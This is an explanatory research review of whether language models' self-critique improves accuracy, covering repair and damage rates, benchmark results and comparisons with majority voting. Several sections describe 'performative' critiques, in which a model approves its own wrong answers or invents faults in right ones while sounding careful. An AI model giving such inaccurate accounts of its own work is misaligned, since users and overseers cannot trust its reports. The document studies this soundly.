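# Does self-critique make language models more accurate, or is it performative?

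## What is self-critique, and how can a real correction be told from a performance?

In self-critique, a language model assesses its own answer in writing, usually before revising it. Language models, which chatbots such as ChatGPT run on, are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. They make mistakes, and an easy and popular response is to ask them to check their work, argue the other side or find the flaw. According to a survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, the hypothesis behind this is that recognising an error is easier than avoiding one. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked why a model that can correct its answer did not give the correct answer to begin with.

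When a model reviews its answers, it can correct wrong ones but also change right ones to wrong. Whether self-critique is worthwhile depends partly on whether it fixes more answers than it spoils.

### The review loop

In self-critique, a model answers a question, critiques its answer, and then revises it. Self-Refine, a well-known 2023 method, repeats the last two steps. Huang and colleagues printed a full run of the three steps with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on a problem from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The problem asks how much Christina will spend on gift bags for a party. She invites 16 friends and needs 0.75 bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them will not turn up, and each bag costs $2. GPT-3.5 first subtracted the four absent friends, which left 12, and then multiplied by 0.75. This took off the absent guests twice and gave 9 bags and a total of $18.

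The experimenters then typed "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." In its critique, the model multiplied 16 by three quarters just once and got 12 bags and $24. Finally, the experimenters asked for an improved answer, and the model correctly answered $24.

This critique was useful because the recalculation was correct, but its explanation was muddled. It described the assumption of 0.75 bags per invited guest as an error, although the problem states that figure, and it didn't mention the double subtraction.

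In an empty critique of the same $18 answer, the model might write that it has gone through each step, that the reasoning correctly accounts for the guests who stay away, and that the total is correct. The revision then repeats $18. The critique mentions the relevant detail and sounds careful, so a reader who didn't already know the answer would have trouble ranking it below the real critique.

Huang and colleagues also printed an example in which the first answer was right. Terry eats two yogurts a day, at four for $5, and GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that 30 days of yogurt cost him $75. Given the same instruction to find problems, which presupposes that there are some, it then reported a mistake in this correct calculation.

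### Kinds of review

In *unaided self-correction*, the model gets only the question and its own output. Papers call this intrinsic self-correction, a term Huang and colleagues defined. Its weakness is that it is circular. As Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a model that got something wrong because it lacks some knowledge cannot find that knowledge by rereading its own output.

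*Outside feedback* is information that the model did not produce, such as a test result, a retrieved source or a person's comment. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) isolates the difference it can make. A model corrected its own transcripts of speech from three collections of recordings, once from the text alone and once with the audio. From text alone, it introduced errors into 31.9%, 16.3% and 12.8% of the transcripts that had none. With the audio, the figures were 2.6%, 1.0% and 2.3%. In one case the text-only version changed a correct "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing", which was plausible from the text alone. The model also repaired slightly less with the audio, so in this setting the audio helped mostly by leading it to make fewer changes. Tayal and colleagues note that outside feedback can fail too, because a model may receive an accurate error report and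 misread the cause.

A *verifier* is a model, or a separate call to the same model, that judges an answer rather than producing one. If the verifier is the same model and gets no new information, the review is still unaided, however the software assigns the roles. A different model's review counts as outside feedback, though it can be wrong, because it brings judgements that the first model did not produce.

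In *debate*, several model instances exchange arguments and then either revise their answers or leave the decision to a judge. If the instances are copies of one model, they are likely to make the same errors.

*Majority vote*, which papers call self-consistency, is an alternative to all of these. The model answers the same question several times independently, and the most common answer is used. Kamoi and colleagues do not count this as self-correction, because no answer is revised, but they want it as a baseline because the extra computation a review needs could be used for more attempts instead. Voting amplifies whatever the model tends to say. On a yes-or-no question, taking the majority of three independent answers raises a 60% chance of being right to about 65%, but lowers a 40% chance to about 35%.

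Intelligence agencies use a human counterpart to self-critique called structured analytic techniques (SATs), which are written procedures meant to make an analyst's reasoning explicit and less biased. Examples include devil's advocacy and the analysis of competing hypotheses, which scores the evidence against every rival explanation. SATs are a fair comparison because they also ask reasoners to attack their own conclusions, often without new evidence.

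### Performative critique

Performative critique is text that reads like a critique but does not depend on whether the answer is wrong. This definition does not assume that the model wants to deceive or please anyone. A model could produce such text simply by imitating critiques in its training data.

Performative self-critique either approves errors or invents faults. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) makes the same distinction for a critic that reviews another model's answers, and finds that approvals of wrong answers outnumber fabricated objections in every pairing of models it tests. In most of those approvals, the critic accepted the other model's framing of the problem without checking it.

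*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) gives real examples. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 100 olympiad mathematics problems, 52 of them correctly. A reviewer then accepted or rejected each solution with a written critique, and Gemini revised each rejected solution once. When Gemini reviewed itself, it rejected a correct count of 17 circles because of an irrelevant theorem about triangles, then changed the answer to 7. A much weaker reviewer, Llama 3.1 8B, approved a solution ending in 6 when the right answer was 133. It restated the solution's steps in fluent mathematical prose and called them correct. Tanveer chose these transcripts for clarity, so they show what the two forms look like, not how common they are.

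Self-critique can be performative to varying degrees, which can't be judged from a single critique. A reviewer can catch every mistake by rejecting everything, or be right about every correct answer by approving everything, so the test is whether it rejects wrong answers more often than right ones. In Tanveer's experiment, the weak reviewer rejected 2 of the 48 wrong answers and none of the 52 right ones, changed no final answer, and doubled the amount of text used. Gemini's self-review rejected 41 of the wrong answers and 18 of the right ones, so it did track error, but it also invented faults in about a third of the correct answers.

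Revisions need to be counted separately from critiques. Gemini wrongly rejected 18 correct answers but changed only three of them on revision, and all three became wrong. It returned the other 15 unchanged. The process looked fairly safe because Gemini didn't act on most of its bad criticism. Tanveer calculates that if it had acted on every false rejection, accuracy would have ended up lower than with no review at all.

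### The arithmetic of repair and damage

A review has four possible outcomes. A right answer survives or breaks, and a wrong answer gets fixed or stays wrong. The *repair rate*, c, is the share of wrong answers that review turns into right ones. The *damage rate*, d, is the share of right answers that it turns into wrong ones. If the model starts with accuracy a, then

accuracy after review = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)c.

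The first term is the share of answers that were right and stayed right, and the second is the share that were wrong and got fixed. Review therefore raises accuracy only if (1 − a)c is greater than ad. Several papers give this formula in different notation, including *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) and *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026). The formula is simple arithmetic, so it holds for any set of questions on which someone has counted the four outcomes.

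If a model gets 80% of answers right before review (a = 0.80), and the review breaks 5% of the right answers (d = 0.05) and fixes 15% of the wrong ones (c = 0.15), then out of 100 questions it breaks 4 of the 80 right answers and fixes 3 of the 20 wrong ones. Accuracy falls to 0.79, even though the review is three times as likely to fix a given wrong answer as to break a given right one. For the review to help, c would have to exceed 0.80 × 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.20.

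The same two rates give quite different results at other starting points:

| Accuracy before review | After review (c = 0.15, d = 0.05) | Repair rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.033 |
| 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.075 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.150 |
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.200 |
| 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.950 |

Rearranging the condition shows that review helps a model whose initial accuracy is below c/(c + d), here 0.75, and hurts one above it. Reitich points out that at 95% accuracy, even a perfect repair rate can't make up for a damage rate above 1 in 19.

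A before-and-after accuracy score gives only the difference between the number of answers fixed and the number broken, so it is a poor guide to whether real correction took place. Huang and colleagues reported that GPT-4 fell from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after one round of unaided review. Reitich points out that, since nine answers were wrong at the start, GPT-4 may have fixed all nine and broken 17, or fixed none and broken eight. Only the first would be evidence of real correction. Fixes and breakages need to be counted separately for recent models too. In *SIRIS* (2026), a test of whether models can tell when errors in a simulator matter to a research conclusion, review led GPT-5.6 Sol to correct 31 choices and introduce 10 new errors. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15, for a gain of one point.

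Asking for harsher criticism does not solve this, because the repair and damage rates tend to rise and fall together. Yang and colleagues tested three review prompts on Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, and averaged the results over three benchmarks. Asking the question again gave a repair rate of 29% and a damage rate of 9%. A prompt that pressed the model to find errors raised repair to 49% and damage to 32%. At face value, these averages mean the harsher prompt lowered the break-even accuracy from about 76% to about 60%, so fewer models would benefit from it.

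### Why the same reviewer helps on hard questions and harms on easy ones

Most first answers to hard questions are wrong, so a reviewer has more errors to correct and fewer right answers to spoil than it would on easy questions. A reviewer that corrects wrong answers and spoils right ones at constant rates can therefore raise accuracy on a hard test and lower it on an easy one, even though its reviewing ability hasn't changed.

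*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports two cases in which self-review corrected the same share of wrong answers but had opposite effects on accuracy. Llama 3.1 70B started at 89% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. Its review corrected 35% of the wrong answers and spoiled 5.4% of the right ones, and its accuracy fell by 1.1 points. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B started at 17.4% on GSM8K. Its review also corrected 35% of the wrong answers and spoiled a much larger share of the right ones, 19.1%, yet its accuracy rose by 25.5 points.

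That second gain deserves some suspicion. Yang and colleagues measured 71% for the older Llama 3 8B on the same benchmark, so a starting score of 17.4% suggests that something other than arithmetic went wrong the first time. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) describes a likely cause. Scoring programs mark an attempt wrong if they cannot find a final answer in the model's text. If the first attempt runs out of room or ignores the requested format and the second does not, the score can record a repair even though the model may have changed nothing in its reasoning. If only the second attempt has such a problem, the score can record damage. In 12 test settings where an appreciable share of answers was unreadable, Chen and colleagues found that these format effects were larger than the effects of genuine changes of answer. Their evidence comes mostly from small models, but for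 any model it is worth counting repairs and damage only where the program could read both answers.

On a very hard test, self-review can raise a model's score even when it ruins most of the model's right answers, because there are few right answers to lose and many wrong ones to fix. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested unaided review on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. DeepSeek V3.1 began with 13.5% right. Review made well over half of those answers wrong, a loss of 8.5 points, but it also corrected wrong answers worth 15 points, so the score rose to 20%. At the same rates, a model that began at 50% would drop to about 27%.

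Difficulty can also change the repair and damage rates, and the pattern may then reverse, because a question may be so hard that the model cannot recognise the right answer when it produces it. Reitich had one model choose between two candidate answers to each GSM8K problem and sorted the problems by length. The longest problems had the lowest initial accuracy, 54%, and were the only group in which choosing lowered accuracy. Repair was about 4% and damage about 7.5%. The group held 134 problems, and Reitich picked the sorting rule after looking at several, so the result is only suggestive. It is still enough to rule out a policy of reviewing answers simply because the questions are hard.

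### Repeated rounds

If the correction rate c and the damage rate d stay the same in every round, repeated review moves accuracy towards c/(c + d), which is also the break-even accuracy for a single round. Each round replaces accuracy a with c + (1 − c − d)a, so the distance to that limit shrinks by a factor of 1 − c − d. With c = 0.15 and d = 0.05, the limit is 0.75 and the factor is 0.80. A model that starts at 0.80 falls to 0.79, then 0.782, then about 0.776, while a model that starts at 0.40 climbs towards the same 0.75. Accuracy can approach 100% only if the damage rate is zero. Experiments that consult the answer key and stop revising once the answer is right meet that condition, which is why they report such flattering results.

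Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this limit in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and found that rates estimated from a single round predicted accuracy curves over five rounds well. Their set-up made the rates more likely to stay constant, because the model saw only its latest answer each time, not its earlier attempts.

Real rates are likely to change between rounds. The easy mistakes get fixed first, so the wrong answers left for round two are harder to fix and c falls. The right answers that are easiest to overturn are also lost first, so d may fall too. If the model can see its earlier critiques, its task in round three also differs from its task in round one. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that DeepSeek gained little after the first round, while GPT-3.5 and Claude kept improving through the third. It attributes this to calculation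 slips, which are easier to catch on rereading than a wrong approach and made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but 22% of DeepSeek's. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025), which ran five rounds, most accuracy curves were roughly flat after the first revision.

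## Does asking a model to review its own answer make it more accurate?

Asking a model to review its own answer does not reliably make it more accurate. Unaided review lowers accuracy about as often as it raises it. The clearest gains come on tasks where an answer is much easier to check than to find. Researchers were more hopeful in early 2023.

### The first results

In *Self-Refine* (2023), Madaan, Tandon and colleagues ran the loop of answer, critique and revision for up to four rounds. Their prompts included examples of good feedback, which pointed to a specific phrase and proposed a concrete change. They tried this on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and reported an average improvement of about 20 points. GPT-4's scores on six of the tasks show how uneven the improvement was:

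| Task | Basis of the score | First answer | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue replies | Judges' preference | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a text | Judges' preference | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Inventing acronyms | Judges' preference | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Writing a sentence from 20–30 given concepts | Share of concepts included | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Speeding up code | Share of programs improved | 27.3 | 36.0 |
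| Grade-school maths | Share solved | 92.9 | 93.1 |

For dialogue, the two scores add up to 100 with every model, so they are presumably the percentages of head-to-head comparisons that each version won. If so, judges preferred GPT-4's revised reply about three times out of four. This is good evidence that revision made the replies more appealing, but not necessarily more accurate.

Maths was the only one of these tasks with a single right answer, and the method barely improved accuracy on it. GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1% and ChatGPT went from 74.8% to 75.0%. Madaan and colleagues think this was because the models failed to notice errors. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. Since ChatGPT got about a quarter of the problems wrong, it must have approved at least three quarters of its wrong answers. When an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong, accuracy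 rose by more than five percentage points.

The content of the critique mattered more on some tasks than on others. On sentiment reversal, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. On acronyms, GPT-3.5's first attempts scored 41.6. Repeated rewriting without feedback raised the score to 48.0, and the full method raised it to 56.4, so over 40% of the full method's gain was achievable without any critique.

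### Gains that depended on the answer key

Later that year, Huang and colleagues tested unaided review on three sets of questions with definite answers: GSM8K (grade-school maths problems), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts, here from memory). GPT-3.5 answered the full sets (100 questions for HotpotQA), and GPT-4 answered samples of 100 or 200. The last column shows the results when the experimenters used the answer key to end the review as soon as the model was right.

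| Model and test | First answer (%) | One round of review | Two rounds | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

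Papers on two earlier methods, RCI and Reflexion, had reported large gains on these tests while using the answer key in this way. Using the key sets the damage rate to zero, so accuracy cannot fall. In practice, someone who has the key also has little need for the model's answers.

The gains with the answer key are weak evidence of reasoning. CommonSenseQA offers five options per question, so a program that was told when its choice was wrong and guessed among the remaining options, up to twice, would fix half of its errors on average. That would raise accuracy from 75.8% to about 87.9%, only slightly below the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached.

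GPT-3.5's fall to 38.1% on CommonSenseQA is the largest drop in the table. Huang and colleagues explain that the wrong options on this test often seem somewhat relevant, so a prompt to find problems can push the model towards one of them. After two rounds, the accuracy of Meta's Llama 2 70B fell on both of its tests, from 62% to 36.5% on GSM8K and from 64% to 36.5% on CommonSenseQA.

Huang and colleagues also found that most of the apparent self-correction in one Self-Refine result came from giving the model an instruction late. The task was to write from a list of concepts. The first prompt didn't clearly ask the model to use all of them, but the feedback step pointed out any that were missing. When they repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5, coverage rose from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put the full requirement in the first prompt, the first attempt covered 81.8% of the concepts, and reviewing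 it lowered coverage to 75.1%.

### How much the prompt explains

In *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024), Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues argued that Huang and colleagues' prompt caused much of the loss in accuracy because it told the model to find problems, implying that there were some. In one example, GPT-3.5 was asked where you can find a snake in tall grass and correctly chose "field". When told to find problems with its answer, it reasoned that snakes also live elsewhere and switched to "tropical forest". When asked instead to verify whether its response gave the most appropriate answer, it kept "field".

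They compared prompts on six benchmarks. With Huang and colleagues' wording, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B lost between 6 and 12 points on average, although Mistral 7B gained just under one. With neutral wording, all four models gained between 0.6 and 1.1 points. So the wording explains most of the loss, but removing its bias left only a small benefit. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.92% to 76.00%, or one more correct answer out of 1,221 questions.

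Liu and colleagues also blamed temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable word. A reviewer's verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" is also a choice of words, so a higher temperature flips some verdicts at random. If most first answers are right, random flips spoil more answers than they fix. This effect was strong in GPT-3.5, which tended to give its verdict before its reasons. GPT-4 Turbo was fairly robust, and Liu and colleagues think this is because it gave its reasons first, which leaves little uncertainty about the verdict.

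The order of reasons and verdict also helps explain where a small gain might come from. GPT-3.5 scored 75.35% on CommonSenseQA when it answered without a chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning a model can write before answering). A review that reasoned before judging raised this to 75.92%. The model got the same 75.92% when it reasoned on its first attempt, so in this case review only made up for reasoning that the first attempt had skipped.

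Setting the temperature to zero and wording the prompt neutrally do not, in general, make unaided review improve accuracy. Huang and colleagues had already run GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 at temperature zero, with a prompt that said the answer could be either correct or incorrect, and accuracy still fell. Liu and colleagues reply that even the words "correct" and "incorrect" can sway a model, and their own results with such a prompt were mixed. Stronger evidence comes from a larger test, in which Zhang gave 11 models five different review instructions on BoolQ, the yes-or-no reading questions, starting from the same first answers each time. All five instructions lowered average accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it least.

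Liu and colleagues did report much larger gains for Qwen 2.5 14B, an open model from Alibaba, which rose from 74.5% to 88.6% on GSM8K. But the far smaller 3B version scored 85.2% on its first attempt, so the 14B model's low first score may again reflect formatting more than reasoning.

### When self-correction should work

By mid-2024, studies of self-critique had reported both successes and failures, and Kamoi and colleagues tried to reconcile them in a survey. They found that many studies hadn't started from the best answer the model could give with the information available during the review. Some used the answer key in the review, and others held back part of the task until then. Studies of toxic text, for example, often didn't ask the model to avoid harmful text until it revised its answer. For some tasks, Self-Refine used incorrect examples in the first prompt and correct ones in the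 review prompt.

With these studies set aside, Kamoi and colleagues found no major work showing that a model could correct itself in general tasks using feedback from its own prompted review. They identified three situations in which self-correction does work:

- Checking an answer is much easier than producing it. If a model lists politicians born in New York, it can check each name separately. In the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers to make 24, anyone can verify a solution by doing the sum.
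- Reliable outside feedback is available, such as the result of running code.
- Developers have trained the model to give feedback or revise, usually on a large dataset. Many of the methods in the survey used over 100,000 examples.

They concluded that models can usually revise an answer once they have a reliable account of what is wrong with it, but struggle to produce that account themselves. The survey covered work up to May 2024, before companies began releasing reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. These models often check and correct themselves along the way, so they might be better at reviewing their own answers.

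### RefineBench: newer models with and without help

The broadest test of this is *RefineBench* (2025), by Lee, Kim and colleagues, which covers 34 models, including many reasoning models. Its 1,000 problems span 11 domains, with about a third in mathematics, 19% in the humanities and social sciences, and 14% in law. Sources include Korean university essay questions and the California bar exam. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, such as whether an essay makes a particular point. GPT-4.1 marks the answers, and an answer passes only if it meets every criterion. Six experts with doctorates reviewed a sample of the checklists and judged 96% of the criteria appropriate.

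Each model had up to five turns, including its first answer. In the unaided condition, it could revise or stop at each turn but was told nothing about its score. In the guided condition, the experimenters told it which criteria it had failed to meet.

| Model | First answer (% passing) | Unaided, turn 5 | Guided, turn 2 | Guided, turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 76.4 | 94.7 |
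| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 64.8 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4 | 21.8 | 76.9 | 95.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 81.7 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 57.6 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 15.9 | 30.1 |

Models' accuracy barely changed when they reviewed their own answers without help. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1 (before rounding), and the published changes range from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 2.6. Reasoning models did somewhat better than comparable models without reasoning. One version of Qwen3 30B gained 1.4 points with reasoning, while a version without it lost 1.6. Letting Gemini 2.5 Pro think for longer improved its answers overall but didn't make its later revisions much more useful.

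The guided results don't isolate the ability to find errors. Lee and colleagues wrote most of the checklists from reference answers, so an unmet criterion may give away part of the solution. Without the checklists, the models also couldn't know exactly what the marker wanted. In a further experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro saw the complete checklist without being told which criteria it had missed, and it went from 29.5% to 75.8%. It could apparently find many of the gaps itself once it knew the standard. For an essay question, then, some of the unaided failure probably comes from not knowing the marking scheme, which more careful rereading wouldn't fix. The strict pass mark also hides partial progress, since a revision that fixes three of four faults still fails.

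When the experimenters revealed only half of the criteria, the models addressed those but made little progress on the rest.

DeepSeek-R1 seems to do most of its useful review before giving its first answer, which may be one reason why a reasoning model gains so little from another turn. In its transcripts, it often checked itself and tried other approaches on the first attempt. On the second turn its reasoning was about 70% shorter, and self-checking in particular became much rarer. In one example, by the third turn it mostly confirmed that its previous answer was consistent.

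RefineBench reports two exceptions. Lee and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 improved its answers on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, although it gained only 0.8 points on RefineBench itself. The competition has 30 problems, so a few corrections can noticeably change the score. The second exception is law, where Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0 without help. Perhaps a model reviewing a legal essay can add a missing issue without changing the rest. But GPT-5 improved in mathematics and statistics and did poorly in law, so the subject alone doesn't determine whether review helps.

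### Tasks that are easy to check

More recent results support Kamoi and colleagues' first condition. Stav and colleagues tested five models on satisfiability puzzles, in which the solver must find true-or-false values that make a long logical formula true. Finding these values is hard, but checking them only requires going through the formula. Unaided review raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% and DeepSeek V3.1's from 78.6% to 92.7%. On average, it removed about two thirds of the errors, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong.

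Results were more mixed on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. DeepSeek V3.1 gained almost 12 points on the questions with open answers. On the multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 12.75 points by correcting wrong answers but lost 13.25 by changing right ones. Stav and colleagues had two other models rate how easy each type of task was to check, and the average gain from review tended to be larger on the types rated easier (a correlation of 0.65, where 1 is perfect). Haiku's worst result was in the word game Codenames, which has no clear right answer. It replaced its original clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

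These gains over the first answer are real, but Stav and colleagues didn't test whether using the same amount of computation for fresh attempts would have done as well.

*Beyond Output Critique* (2026) seems to contradict the idea that easy checking is enough for self-review to improve accuracy. It applied one round of Self-Refine to five tasks, including the Game of 24. DeepSeek-R1 dropped from 84.7% to 52.0% on that game, and its average over the five tasks fell from 69% to 61%. OpenAI's o3-mini, also a reasoning model, fell from 73% to 70% on average. Bad reasoning may not explain all of these drops. Under another review method in the same experiment, o3-mini fell from 86.7% to zero on the Game of 24, and a formatting problem seems more likely than the model having abandoned every correct solution.

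The same experiment tested a different kind of second pass, in which the model restated the task in general terms, listing its variables and constraints, and then produced a new solution. This raised average accuracy to 78% for o3-mini, to 72% for DeepSeek-R1, and from 34% to 51% for GPT-4o. The model still saw its earlier answer, but it was solving the problem again more than criticising that answer.

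### Medicine and translation

Medical questions suit self-review less well, because a model often can't check a diagnosis from the question alone. In *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* (2026), Zhan, Cui and Zhang had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini review each answer up to ten times, stopping when the model accepted its answer.

| Test | GPT-4o, before and after (%) | GPT-4o-mini, before and after (%) |
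|---|---|---|
| MedQA, US licensing exams (1,273 questions) | 87.8 → 88.8 | 74.8 → 76.0 |
| HeadQA, Spanish specialist exams (244) | 91.4 → 90.6 | 79.1 → 79.1 |
| PubMedQA, research abstracts (500) | 70.8 → 69.0 | 71.6 → 69.6 |

These changes are small. GPT-4o answered two fewer questions correctly on HeadQA and about 13 more on MedQA. It accepted its first answer without revision more than 85% of the time on every test, including PubMedQA, where about 29% of those first answers were wrong. Accuracy didn't improve steadily with more rounds of review. Both models date from 2024, so this is better evidence about medical questions than about current systems.

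In translation, researchers can measure accuracy separately from polish. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026), Tan, Zhu and colleagues had nine models, including GPT-5.2, translate literary texts in seven language pairs and then revise their translations. Revision clearly improved fluency and somewhat improved style and terminology, but did much less for accuracy, meaning fidelity to the original. In the setting they report in most detail, DeepSeek-V3 gained 2.6 points for fluency and lost 0.2 for accuracy. Another model assigned those scores, but human evaluators found the same pattern. When they compared the versions directly, 98% of their preferences favoured the revision for fluency, while their preferences on fidelity were much more mixed.

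Asking for a critique first didn't help either. DeepSeek-V3's overall score rose by 3.6 points when the prompt only asked for a better translation, and by 3.5 when the model had to list errors before revising. A prompt aimed at accuracy raised accuracy by one point but produced a smaller overall gain. Tan and colleagues conclude that the models shift a text towards the way they would naturally write it, rather than finding and fixing mistakes. If so, this also helps explain the early Self-Refine results, where revision did best when judges chose the version they preferred. Readers who can't check the original will probably assume that a smoother translation is also more faithful.

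### The newest models

There appear to be no published tests of unaided self-correction on the leading models released in the second half of 2026, such as GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. Results from slightly older models give mixed evidence about how these would perform.

A stronger model may be worse at fixing its remaining errors. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites work by Li that found that weaker models correct themselves at a higher rate, because stronger models' mistakes are deeper. Stav and colleagues' counts support this only in part. On the open-answer questions of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the strongest of the five models and repaired about 9% of its wrong answers, against 14% to 24% for the others. On the multiple-choice questions it repaired 25%, which was close to the best rate. Its accuracy on the open-answer questions still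 rose slightly because it changed only about 0.5% of its right answers to wrong ones. It started at 81% accuracy and repaired few errors, so changing more than about 2.2% of its right answers to wrong ones would have lowered its accuracy.

Formatting problems could also distort the results of these tests on newer systems. Chen and colleagues tested two large recent models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, in five settings. Review appeared to raise accuracy by as much as 27.5 points. But among questions where the scoring program could read the answers from both before and after review, the net gain was zero in all five settings. The samples were small, so this doesn't rule out a modest real effect.

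Researchers may also have lost interest in the question. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and report that work on unaided self-correction has become rare. Almost every new system they found bases its critique on an outside signal, such as the result of running code or a retrieved document.

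## Is a critique worth more than another attempt?

For small models doing mathematics, a critique is usually worth less than another attempt. A review takes several times as much text as a single answer, so a gain over the first answer doesn't show that the critique was a better use of that text than more attempts. A fairer comparison is with a majority vote among separate answers that use the same total amount of text. Results for larger models are mixed. Majority voting isn't possible for an essay or a plan.

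### How an equal-cost comparison works

Three rounds of critique and revision take seven calls to the model, one for the first answer and two for each round. Seven calls could instead generate seven answers for a majority vote.

The number of calls is only a rough measure of computation, because a critique may be much shorter than a solution. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) therefore counted every token that a method generated (tokens are the words and word fragments that models read and write). To estimate how accurate a majority vote would be with the same number of tokens, Mirzaei had the model answer each question 16 times independently. A program then drew random sets of 1 to 16 of these answers and recorded the accuracy of each set's majority answer and the set's total tokens. Averaging over 200 draws of each size gave a curve of accuracy against tokens, and Mirzaei compared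 each method with the point on the curve where voting used the same number of tokens.

For example, Qwen2.5 1.5B, a very small open model, used an average of 297 tokens to answer a GSM8K problem once. Three rounds of Self-Refine took 1,784 tokens, about as many as six attempts. A majority vote using that many tokens gets 78.3% of problems right, compared with 72.0% for Self-Refine.

This accounting favors self-critique because it leaves out the tokens a model reads. A model has to reread its draft to critique it, but it reads only the question to make a fresh attempt.

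### Seven methods against a vote

Mirzaei compared seven methods with the vote: a single chain of thought, a prompt to plan first, Self-Refine, debate, Best-of-N, and two versions of Reflexion. In Best-of-N, the model writes eight answers and picks one. In standard Reflexion, the model judges its answer and, if it judges the answer wrong, reflects on the error and tries again. Mirzaei added a forced version that skips the judgment and always runs three rounds.

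The models were Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), though the largest ran only four of the methods. They were tested on 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, a set of competition problems, which gave 36 comparisons with the vote. No method reliably beat the vote, and ten results were reliably worse, but only two of those ten remain so after a stricter correction for making 36 comparisons at once. But Self-Refine, forced Reflexion and Best-of-N scored below the vote in all 18 of their comparisons. Mirzaei grouped these three after seeing some results, but a grouping chosen in advance, with debate in place of Best-of-N, also scored below the vote every time.

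| Model and test | One answer (%) | Self-Refine | Vote at that cost | Forced Reflexion | Vote at that cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0 | 72.0 | 78.3 | 71.3 | 76.3 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 53.6 | 43.3 | 52.3 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3 | 83.3 | 88.1 | 83.3 | 88.6 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3 | 58.7 | 63.7 | 60.7 | 64.9 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7 | 88.7 | 92.3 | 87.3 | 92.9 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 73.0 | 63.3 | 73.5 |

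In five of the six settings, Self-Refine scored exactly the same as a single answer. Its revisions may have changed nothing, or fixed as many answers as they broke, but the extra text did not improve accuracy. Using the same amount of text for a vote among several answers would have raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.3 points.

### Judging and counting the same eight answers

Self-Refine and a vote differ in several ways, so Mirzaei also compared two methods that differ only in the last step. In Best-of-N, the model generates eight answers and then picks the one it thinks is most likely to be correct. In the other method, a program takes the same eight answers and picks the most common one.

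| Model and test | Most common answer (% right) | Model's choice (% right) | Questions where they differed (of 150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.3 | 30 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 58.0 | 46.7 | 55 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 89.3 | 84.0 | 17 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 69.3 | 52.0 | 48 |
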